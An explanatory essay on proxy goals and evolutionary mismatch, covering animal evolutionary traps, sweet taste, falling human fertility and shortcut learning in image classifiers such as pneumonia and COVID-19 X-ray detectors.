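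$$p(x)\,B>(1-p(x))\,C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p(x)>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

An animal doesn't need to calculate any of this, because selection favours individuals whose reactions come close to the rule, with $p(x)$ fixed by their ancestors' environment. *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) describes a Cuban tree frog that swallowed a Christmas light in a Florida garden. For thousands of years, a small glow on a tree had come from an insect, and the frog's reaction suited that earlier environment.

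Suppose the frog gains 10 units from catching an insect and loses 1 from a wasted lunge. It should then attack any glow that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being an insect. In the ancestral forest, nearly every glow was likely enough to be an insect. In a garden where only 1 glow in 100 is an insect, each attack loses 0.89 units on average ($0.01\times10-0.99\times1$), but the frog still attacks as its ancestors did.

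According to the model, a new object is more likely to fool an animal if it closely resembles an old cue, if that cue was reliable, and if missing the real thing was harmful. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* applies the same reasoning to danger. Prey that evolved among many deadly predators tend to flee from new ones too, because fleeing unnecessarily did their ancestors little harm. Australian bush rats, for example, respond more strongly to unfamiliar predators that are closely related to familiar ones. The same caution can also keep animals away from good food or safe habitat.

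Animals can also ignore something new. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to three options (approach, avoid and ignore), which makes it possible to separate severe mistakes from moderate ones. A frog that ignores a new kind of edible insect misses a meal, while one that avoids it also spends energy getting away.

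An exaggerated cue that strengthens a response in one species can weaken it in another. A cuckoo chick's begging calls can induce reed warblers to bring it extra food, and biologists have treated those calls as a supernormal stimulus. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment in which researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The females did not bring more food, and the males brought less.

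Species that do make mistakes may still survive if individuals learn, if selection favours those with a weaker preference, or if enough good habitat remains. Learning works only if an animal experiences the result of its choice and connects the two. That is impossible if the first mistake is fatal or the animal makes the choice only once, and difficult if the result comes too late. A frog that leaves a pond after spawning never finds out that the pond dried up and its tadpoles died.

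Learning can even strengthen a mistake. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which are easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. To correct the habit, they would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them every time.

### What counts as an evolutionary trap

In an *evolutionary trap*, a once reliable cue leads an animal to choose a worse option over an available better one. Not every supernormal stimulus does this. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, set two criteria for a trap. Animals must either prefer the harmful option to the alternatives (a "severe" trap) or choose it as readily (an "equal-preference" trap), and those that choose it must survive or reproduce less well.

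The comparison with a better option matters for the same reason as in the definition of regret. If every available option is bad, a poor result is evidence of a poor environment, and the animal may still be choosing as well as it can.

The three cases meet the criteria to different degrees. Tinbergen's birds preferred the dummies, but plaster eggs were not a hazard in the wild. The beetles come closer to meeting the criteria. Robertson and Blumstein state that the males ignored fertile females nearby, but the test with four stubbies involved only bottles and didn't measure how many offspring the males lost. The evidence for aquatic insects is stronger. Eggs on asphalt always die, and the flies by the Hudson chose trays that polarised light more than water does over trays that matched water. But Robertson and colleagues consider it unclear whether artificial polarised light has reduced insect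 populations.

Robertson and Blumstein cite a trap that wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly. They searched 594 papers and found 43 that met both criteria and concerned species whose conservation status was known. These papers covered 100 species, about half of them threatened with extinction. This may be because traps endanger species, or only because biologists tend to study rare ones.

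### Preferences for traits that never existed

Ecologists have a poor record of predicting traps. Robertson and colleagues note that researchers identified all of the more than 50 known habitat-choice traps only after people had created them by accident. They suggest measuring how animals respond to a cue both inside and outside its natural range, as they did with the trays, to find dangerous preferences before anyone builds something that triggers them.

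An animal may also favour something that resembles no cue its ancestors used. Robertson's *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* distinguishes traps that mimic an old cue from those that involve an entirely new signal. The second kind works through *hidden preferences*, responses to features the species has never encountered. These preferences are by-products of how the animal's senses and brain work, and they do not affect behaviour until the feature appears.

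Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension of the tail fin, called a sword, and females prefer males that have one. The platyfish, a close relative, has no sword. In 1990, the biologist Alexandra Basolo reported attaching coloured or transparent plastic swords to male platyfish. Female platyfish preferred the males with coloured swords. Basolo concluded that the preference existed before the sword evolved, and that the sword exploited it.

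The first of two difficulties with this conclusion is that family trees based on DNA later suggested that the common ancestor of swordtails and platyfish had a sword, which the platyfish lost. The platyfish's preference for swords could therefore be left over from a time when it served a purpose. In 1995, however, Basolo found the same preference in *Priapella*, a related group in which no species has a sword. This is much stronger evidence than the platyfish provide that the preference evolved before the sword.

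The second difficulty is identifying what the females prefer. In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed female swordtails video animations of males. The females preferred a male with a sword to one without, but the preference disappeared when the researchers enlarged the swordless male to the same total length. The hidden preference may therefore be an ordinary preference for large males, which a male with a sword can satisfy without growing a larger body. If so, a sword attracts female swordtails in roughly the way a stubbie attracts male jewel beetles, except that the sword evolved through selection on the males.

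Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tried to explain where hidden preferences come from. In 1993, they reported simulations in which small artificial neural networks evolved to recognise simple images representing their own species. The networks also responded to images that had played no part in their evolution, and they responded more strongly to some exaggerated forms than to the originals, although no one had selected for these preferences.

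For example, suppose a network has to respond to birds with 5-centimetre tails and ignore birds with 2-centimetre tails. The rule "response equals tail length minus 3.5" works, giving 1.5 for the first and −1.5 for the second. But it also gives 6.5 for a 10-centimetre tail, more than four times the response to the right species. A rule that peaked at 5 centimetres would do equally well on the original two birds, so selection on those birds alone can't favour one rule over the other.

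In *An Exaggerated Preference for Simple Neural Network Models of Signal Evolution?* (1995), Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued that such simple networks were a poor basis for conclusions about real nervous systems. A brain has to recognise a mate from many angles and distances and against many backgrounds, which may remove some biases and create others. The simulations show that hidden preferences can arise without any selection for them, but not how common such preferences are in animals or which ones a given species will have.

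These experiments are the closest biology comes to finding a hidden preference before nature exposes it. But Basolo had a strong hint, because a related species already had the trait. The flies' response to polarised light was also easier to predict than most, because the researchers knew which cue the insects used and could vary it along a single scale. Without such a hint, an experimenter has to guess which of countless artificial objects to try.

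### Sweetness and what it used to indicate

Sugar is a familiar human example. People and most other mammals taste sweetness through a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025) describes newborns sucking and making positive facial expressions in response to sweet tastes, and evidence of similar responses in the womb. In ancestral diets, sweetness indicated breast milk, ripe fruit and other safe sources of quick energy, which growing children especially need.

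Two changes separated sweetness from that benefit. First, sugar became abundant. It was once a luxury for a small elite, but by 1900 it supplied nearly a fifth of the calories in the English diet, according to the anthropologist Sidney Mintz's *Sweetness and Power* (1985). Refined sugar contains energy, so sweetness is still an accurate cue for it, but extra energy does little for someone who already has enough. Second, chemists invented sweeteners such as saccharin and sucralose, which taste sweet but provide almost no energy.

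People vary in how much sweetness they like. Armitage and colleagues describe three groups that researchers have found in Europe, North America and Asia. Extreme sweet-likers enjoy a sugar solution more the stronger it is. Moderate sweet-likers, the largest group, like it best at about 86 grams of sugar per litre. Sweet-dislikers like it less the sweeter it gets. Only extreme sweet-likers follow a rule like "the more the better", so a very sweet drink is not a supernormal stimulus for everyone.

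### Saccharin against cocaine

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) tested how strongly sweetness can motivate an animal by giving rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each daily session began with four trials in which the rats could try each lever twice, followed by eight choices between the two, ten minutes apart. The rats were young adult males that had never had cocaine, refined sugar or sweeteners, and they had free access to food and water in their home cages.

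The main group of 43 rats, for which both levers worked, showed a clear preference for saccharin on the second day. Overall, 94% of the animals preferred it. They chose cocaine in only about 16% of trials, although 30 other rats, for which only the cocaine lever worked, learned to prefer that lever by day 11. The rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst alone doesn't explain their choice of saccharin. A separate group of ten showed the same preference for water with 4% ordinary sugar, so the result didn't depend on the sweetener having no calories.

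The researchers then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and increased the number of lever presses needed for either reward from two to eight. The rats still chose saccharin, as did 11 rats that had previously been given access to cocaine for six hours a day and had more than tripled their intake, a common sign of addiction.

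To explain the preference, Lenoir and colleagues speculate that because sweet receptors evolved in environments poor in sugar, concentrated sweetness may produce an abnormally strong reward signal that can override self-control and lead to addiction. Parts of their own data fit this poorly. When they combined results from 18 earlier papers, cocaine raised dopamine, a chemical central to reward learning, far more than sugar or saccharin did. If sweetness produces a stronger signal, it must do so in some other way. The sugar water was also only 4% sugar, less than half the concentration in a ripe apple, so the experiment shows a strong preference for sweetness but not a special effect of unnatural concentrations.

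The experiment also can't show that people would choose as the rats did. In a monkey study that the researchers discuss, every animal preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rodents, or a dry pellet may be less attractive than a sweet drink. A choice between two levers is also a poor guide to how people choose when they have access to drugs, money, company and other food. Above all, the researchers measured preference, not the number of surviving offspring, so the experiment meets at most the first criterion for a trap.

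### Is the taste for sugar really a mismatch?

An *evolutionary mismatch* is a trait that served fitness in the environment where it evolved but serves it less well in a changed one. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), anyone claiming a mismatch must identify the population, the trait and how organisms inherit it, and must show the selection pressures and the trait's effects on fitness in both environments.

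There is good evidence that the taste for sugar is inherited. Newborns like sweetness before they have had much chance to learn it. Differences between adults are also partly genetic. Armitage and colleagues cite earlier family and twin studies that attributed 41% to 49% of the variation in liking for strong sugar solutions to genes, and 27% for a weaker one. Experience, such as an illness that puts someone off a food, could explain much of the rest.

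One rival explanation of why people eat so much sugar involves gut microbes. Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014), in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, propose that these microbes cause cravings for the foods they thrive on, even when this harms their host. They might do so by altering taste receptors, producing chemicals that affect mood, or acting on the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and the brain. If this explanation is right, a craving for sugar might serve the microbes' fitness and would not simply be a human adaptation that has outlived its use.

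The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. People who crave chocolate have different microbial products in their urine from people who don't, even on identical diets, but that doesn't show whether the microbes cause the craving or the craving changes the microbes. Mice raised without any microbes ate more sweets than normal mice and had more sweet receptors in the gut. So microbes can influence the taste for sugar, but in that experiment their presence reduced it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the liking appears at birth, before an infant's gut has a settled population of microbes.

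Another explanation is that cravings reflect a nutrient shortage. Alcock and colleagues describe an experiment that could distinguish this from the idea that gut microbes cause cravings. If microbes cause them, animals fed the same simple diet for a long time should come to prefer it, because the microbes that specialise in it would multiply. If shortages cause them, the animals should want new foods that contain what the diet lacked. Both ideas are compatible with the mismatch account, because an inherited liking for sweetness could be one of several influences on how much sugar a person eats.

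The weakest part of the case is sugar's effect on fitness. Armitage and colleagues connect high sugar intake with tooth decay, type 2 diabetes and obesity, but poor health does not necessarily reduce reproduction. Type 2 diabetes usually develops in middle age or later, when most people have already had their children. Selection could still act through the help older people give their relatives, but that effect is probably smaller and much harder to measure.

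Added sugar can reduce fitness in mice at levels that some people consume. *Human-Relevant Levels of Added Sugar Consumption Increase Female Mortality and Lower Male Fitness in Mice* (2013), by James Ruff and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured reproduction directly. The researchers fed mice a diet in which 25% of the calories came from added fructose and glucose, then released them into large enclosures to compete with control mice for territory and mates. Females from the sugar group died at twice the rate of control females. Males from the sugar group held 26% fewer territories and had 25% fewer offspring than control males.

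The evidence in humans is only observational. Elizabeth Hatch and colleagues reported in 2018 that among North American couples trying to conceive, women who had at least one sugary drink a day were about a fifth less likely to become pregnant in any given month than women who had none. The figure for men's intake was similar. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the couples, but people who drink a lot of soda may also differ in ways that questionnaires miss. A lower monthly chance of conception also doesn't necessarily mean fewer children, particularly where couples use contraception to limit their families.

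Sweeteners separate the proxy, sweetness, from its old benefit, energy, more completely than sugar does, but they may do less harm. Someone with plenty to eat loses little by choosing a diet drink, though the same choice could be fatal for someone who is starving.

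## Do falling birth rates fit the pattern?

Animals usually have more young when they have more food. Over the past two centuries, people have gained far more food, wealth and medical care, yet they have fewer children. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) calls this puzzling at first glance from an evolutionary perspective. The case is more direct than that of sugar because it concerns reproduction itself, while the mismatch with sugar has to be traced from diet through health to reproduction.

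### How far birth rates have fallen

The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the current year's birth rates. *Replacement level* is the rate at which each generation is just large enough to replace the one before. It is about 2.1 in rich countries and about 2.2 worldwide, mainly because more children die young in poor countries. The world average fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). Two-thirds of people now live in countries where two adults have fewer than two children on average.

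In the newest estimate, from August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that global fertility is probably below replacement level for the first time in human history. The news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* presents their figures alongside the United Nations' central projection.

| | United Nations | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
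|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate in 2026 | 2.23 | at most 2.19 |
| Peak of world population | 10.29 billion | about 9 billion |
| Year of the peak | 2084 | about 2056 |

The two fertility rates differ by only a few hundredths of a child, less than the likely error in the statistics, so the two economists warn against naming 2026 as the exact year the rates crossed. They base their lower figure on recent birth counts. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The projection dates from 2024, and the UN Population Division has not yet replaced it.

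The recent fall in birth rates has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, so it is not mainly due to rich people having fewer children. In 2025, the rate was about 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

A low birth rate in a single year can simply mean that women are having children later, so Geruso and Spears also looked at how many children women born in the same years had over their lives. Where that number had fallen low, it had not recovered.

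People at first left more descendants in the modern environment, because death rates fell before birth rates did. World population growth peaked at more than 2% a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1% (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026, *Demographic Transitions*).

### Sex and status without children

One explanation is *adaptive lag*, the delay between a change in the environment and the genetic adaptation to it. On this account, people evolved to want sex and status, not a particular number of children. Sex led to pregnancy, and status brought mates and food for a family, so there was little need for a separate desire to maximise descendants. Contraception then let people have sex without having children, and modern careers offered a route to status that competes with raising them. Two hundred years is only about seven generations, which leaves selection little time to respond.

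Status seems to have mattered for reproduction in the past. Colleran (2016) states in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that wealth and status affected fitness for most of human history and in most societies whose birth rates had not yet fallen.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds that modern life may intensify the pursuit of status. People evolved in small groups but now live among strangers and constantly see inflated signs of other people's success, which makes competition seem fiercer. The paper counts very low fertility among the results of mismatch, but as a review it proposes this hypothesis without testing it.

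The lag account is popular but underdeveloped. Colleran found "almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective" and left the account out of the rest of her review. Without a worked-out model, it doesn't predict when births should start to fall, which groups should change first, or where the fall should stop.

### Births fell before the pill

Birth rates began falling too early to fit the simplest version of the lag account, in which modern contraceptives caused the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date the fall in Great Britain's birth rate from 1884 to 1939, so it ended two decades before the United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. Denmark's began in 1886. In France, births started to fall in the eighteenth century, before the mass production of rubber condoms. The Finnish mothers whom Liu and colleagues studied had an average of 5.3 children if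 their first was born in the 1880s, and 2.6 if it was born in the 1940s.

Colleran notes that withdrawal was critical in many fertility declines and still is, and that all populations have probably tried to control reproduction in some way. Since people could already separate sex from pregnancy to some extent, a new technique can't fully explain falling birth rates, and people must also have gained a reason to want smaller families.

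Contraceptives may matter more in later declines, which have been much faster. Among the completed declines that Fernández-Villaverde and Guner measured, those that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* suggests that birth control, with delays, is one reason the part of the trend that countries share has been falling since 1978. But government policy or the faster spread of new ideas about family size could also explain the faster declines.

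### Fewer births, but as many parents

Falling child mortality gave parents one reason to have fewer children. Liu and colleagues used church records of 1,947 Finnish mothers who had their first child between 1880 and 1979. They asked how likely a mother was to raise no child to the age of 15. If each child survives with probability $s$, independently of the others, a mother of $n$ children faces a risk of

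$$(1-s)^n$$

In the 1880s, $s$ was 0.73. A mother with two children then had about a 7% chance of losing both ($0.27^2$), while one with the average of 5.3 had about a 0.1% chance of losing them all. By the 1970s, $s$ was 0.99, and two children were enough to reduce the risk to 0.01%. The true risks were probably higher, because deaths tend to cluster in families, but the risk for a given number of children clearly fell.

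The number of a mother's children who became parents themselves hardly changed. It was 2.0 both for mothers who started having children in the 1880s and for those who started in the 1950s, and it stayed between 1.6 and 2.4 in every decade. The share of children who became parents rose from 37% in the 1880s to 83% in the 1950s.

Even if mothers were adjusting to better conditions, they may still have lost fitness, because fitness depends on how a mother does compared with others living at the same time. A mother in the 1950s who raised five children, 83% of whom became parents, would have had about four children who reproduced, twice the average. The typical mother's regret grew because she fell further behind the best possible result, even though her own result stayed the same.

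This calculation assumes that children from large families would have been as likely to become parents as children from small ones. If having many siblings greatly reduced a person's chances of becoming a parent, a small family could still have been the better choice.

### Does a small family pay off later?

Parents have limited time and money, so the more children they have, the less they can invest in each. In an economy that rewards education, extra investment can keep bringing benefits for many years of a child's life. Colleran describes this as a leading explanation of fertility decline. It has two versions, which have different implications for proxy goals.

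In one version, parents evolved to seek skills, wealth and standing for their children because these once helped the children survive and marry, and so led to more descendants. Parents still invest heavily in each child, but today this makes the child successful without increasing the number of grandchildren. The children's success would then be a proxy goal.

In the other version, low fertility still serves fitness over the long run. Children with more resources might have more children themselves, or their families might be more likely to survive a crisis. But a couple with two children instead of four must have twice as many grandchildren per child to break even, and later generations must make up any shortfall. Colleran adds that in a model of family lines competing through crises, it was extremely difficult to create conditions in which lines with few, late births outlasted those with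 many, early ones.

Liu and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s of farming and herding societies in Kenya, where children's chances of marrying and reproducing depended on how much wealth, such as animals or land, they inherited. This suggests that parents there could have more descendants by having fewer children and leaving more to each.

Researchers have not found such a benefit for modern low fertility. Colleran argues that the advantage of small families would have to lead to extra descendants at some point, and as of 2016 she had found no evidence that justified assuming it does.

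The lack of evidence weakens the long-run version but doesn't refute it. Colleran says it is still unclear how many generations researchers should count, and whether children from smaller families differ in how many descendants they can expect. If the benefit appears only in rare crises, it could take many generations to detect.

### Learning from other people

Cultural explanations start from the fact that people learn much of their behaviour from others, including teachers, friends and admired strangers. Genes pass only from parents to children, but an idea can also spread from someone who has no children.

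The anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd used this difference to explain why low fertility spreads. Competition for prestigious positions is stiff, and people who delay or limit childbearing have more time to compete. Those who succeed are visible, so others copy them. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, while a parent of six mainly influences those six. Copying successful people usually helped our ancestors learn useful skills, but it can also spread habits that reduce fitness.

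In several mathematical models that Colleran reviews, this can work even against natural selection. In one by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, a preference for contraception spreads among people of the same generation, and it spreads faster with more education. It can take over even if selection strongly favours large families, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Lesley Newson and colleagues argue that relatives encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do. Moving to a city or attending school reduces contact with relatives, so the encouragement weakens.

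The timing of the declines supports the cultural account. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict the year each country's birth rate would begin to fall. Income alone predicted it poorly, scoring 0.079 on a standard measure of fit. Adding the number of countries where the fall had already begun raised the score to 0.360. Countries that were close in both geography and language had the strongest influence, while closeness in only one made almost no difference. However, neighbours with similar languages also tend to share trade, schools and policies, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were copying one another.

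Most cultural models can't easily explain how the decline began, because they assume that high-status people already have fewer children and then show how others copy them. Colleran suggests treating the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility as separate problems, which may have different causes. The decline could then have begun when child mortality fell or education became more valuable, and spread through copying.

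Recent work in economics also gives preferences and institutions a large role in the decline. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income or prices can't explain it, and that parenthood has become a lower priority for adults. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that no commonly cited cause fits the worldwide pattern. They conjecture that modern society makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. Small changes in these pressures can have large effects because nobody can have a fraction of a child. If half of women have one child fewer, an average of 1.8 children per woman falls to 1.3.

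### Does status still go with children?

Colleran notes that in populations whose birth rates have already fallen, people with more wealth or status typically have as many children as others or fewer. Among Swedish men, however, richer men have more children than poorer ones, so for them status has not completely lost its connection with reproduction.

Martin Kolk used Swedish registers to compare people's total income from age 20 to 60 with the number of children they had. In every cohort of men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children. Among women, the relationship was negative in the oldest cohorts and gradually became positive.

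These are correlations. Fathers may work longer hours to support a family, and the same qualities may help a man find both a job and a partner. Even so, the Swedish findings are evidence against the simple view that status used to lead to more children and now leads to fewer. A man who seeks a higher income may still have more children than other men of his generation, although men of that generation have fewer than their great-grandfathers did.

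### Is selection already favouring larger families?

People who have more children pass on more copies of their genes, so any inherited tendency to have children should become more common. How quickly this happens depends on how much of the variation is genetic. Felix Tropf and colleagues reported in 2015 that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the differences in number of children among 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands. Twin studies often give higher figures. Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues studied Danish twins and found that the genetic influence changed with social conditions, which makes sense if a desire for children matters more once people can choose whether to have them.

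Human populations can evolve measurably within a few generations. On the Canadian island of Île aux Coudres, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. In 2011, Emmanuel Milot and colleagues attributed much of this drop to selection for earlier childbearing. In the United States, Jonathan Beauchamp found in 2016 that people with more genetic variants linked to longer schooling had slightly fewer children. The estimated effect was a loss of about a month and a half of schooling per generation, but changes in the environment raised schooling by far more.

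A standard formula gives a rough idea of how long a genetic recovery might take. If $\bar n$ is the average number of children, $\operatorname{Var}(n)$ is the variance (a measure of how much people differ), and $h^2$ is the share of that variance passed on through genes, the expected change in one generation is

$$\Delta \bar n = h^2\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(n)}{\bar n}$$

Suppose the average is 1.5 children and the variance always equals the average. With $h^2=0.1$, fertility rises by 0.1 children per generation, so reaching 2.1 takes six generations, or about 180 years. With $h^2=0.2$, it takes three generations. Both figures assume nothing else changes. If new conditions lower fertility by 0.1 children per generation, selection with $h^2=0.1$ only keeps the average where it is.

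Models that include inherited differences in fertility predict larger populations. Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* describes one that predicts 650 million people in North America in 2100, 150 million more than the same model without those differences. The modellers concede that environmental change can outpace evolution. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* quotes one of them accepting that it is still unclear whether fertility would rise above replacement level.

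Families pass on values and religion as well as genes, and some religious groups have had much larger families than average for generations. In *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues show why this doesn't guarantee a recovery. Suppose couples in a high-fertility group have three children on average, but only 60% of the children keep the group's way of life. Each couple then leaves 1.8 members to replace the two of them, so the group shrinks. If 80% stay, each couple leaves 2.4, and the group grows by a fifth per generation.

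Even in the second case, recovery could be slow. Assume that everyone else, including those who leave the group, has 1.5 children per couple, and that all children survive and form couples. If the group starts as 1% of the population, the overall average passes two children per couple only in the tenth generation, after about 300 years. By then, the total population has fallen by more than four-fifths. If the group starts at 10%, passing two takes four generations. The outcome depends heavily on how many children stay and on whether the group's birth rate stays high.

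Martin Kolk and colleagues make a similar point with a model that Colleran discusses. If children closely follow their parents' preferences, large families eventually become dominant. But low fertility can persist if people can keep adopting new ways of life that lead to small families, because selection always lags behind the latest change.

### Which proxy goal, if any?

Falling birth rates show that people with the means to leave more descendants often choose something else and pursue it competently. A couple who plan two children, save for their education and use contraception correctly can still reproduce, and they are not mistaking one object for another, as a beetle does when it tries to mate with a bottle. In this respect, the case resembles the CoinRun agent more closely than most animal traps do.

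Which goal people pursue is much harder to establish. A desire for sex, for status or for successful children could each have led to many descendants in the past and few today, and there is little evidence to favour one over another. Births fell before modern contraceptives, so a desire for sex can't explain the decline on its own. Heavy investment in a few children fits both a desire for status and a desire for successful children. People also want children for their own sake, and many who stop at two may be getting what they want.

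The cultural explanations raise a deeper difficulty, because people keep learning from one another throughout their lives. In CoinRun, the agent had finished training before researchers moved the coin, so its changed behaviour revealed something it had already learned. But someone who wants one child because everyone she admires has one may have acquired that goal recently, and her ancestors may never have had it. Low fertility would then show a new goal spreading through an inherited tendency to copy successful people, and only that tendency would have existed before the environment changed.

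## What have image classifiers and game-playing agents shown?

Unlike people, image classifiers usually stop learning before anyone tests them, which makes it easier to tell what they had already learned.

### Why the usual test misses shortcuts

Developers normally test an image classifier on *held-out* images, which they set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. A good score shows that the classifier hasn't just memorised its training images, but it doesn't show which rule the classifier uses to label new ones.

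*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The held-out images followed the same pattern, so all three rules worked there too. The network did very well on them, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer, because location was what it had learned to use.

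The researchers classify rules by the tests they pass:

| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | Images without the old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative ("star if any pixel is white") | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted (fits only the training images) | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut (location) | works | works | fails |
| Intended (shape) | works | works | works |

A larger held-out set doesn't solve the problem, because a random split puts every accidental regularity into both the training and held-out sets. If the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on every training image, they almost certainly do so on every held-out image too. Adding held-out images only makes the estimate of the shortcut's accuracy more precise.

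Animals can mislead experimenters in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues recount an unpublished case in which rats seemed to use subtle differences in colour to find their way through a maze, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

### A pneumonia detector that used the hospital

One of the best-documented shortcuts comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Many of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and its labels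 counted possible cases more liberally.

The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Ranking the held-out X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

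A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

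None of this proves that the pneumonia detector used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues tested this with five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, held-out X-rays | AUC, Indiana |
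|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better on the held-out X-rays did worse in Indiana, so a developer who chose the network with the best held-out score would have chosen the one that did worst there. The exact order in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. But the gap between held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

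Training a detector for a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time.

Some shortcuts could even work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It could then do well on stored X-rays from any hospital and still miss the condition in an emergency patient who hasn't yet had treatment.

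### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative cases from different sources. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore separated the positive cases from the negative ones perfectly.

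Researchers trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 using 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also dropped when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which suggests that the drop didn't come from comparing mild cases with obvious ones.

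The researchers then edited images to find out what the networks relied on. In one pair of images, one from a positive patient and one from a negative patient, they swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in Spain because they left the patient's lungs unchanged.

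The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease, since maps of the most influential parts of an image sometimes highlighted the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They also warned that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts. Networks can detect a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still work there.

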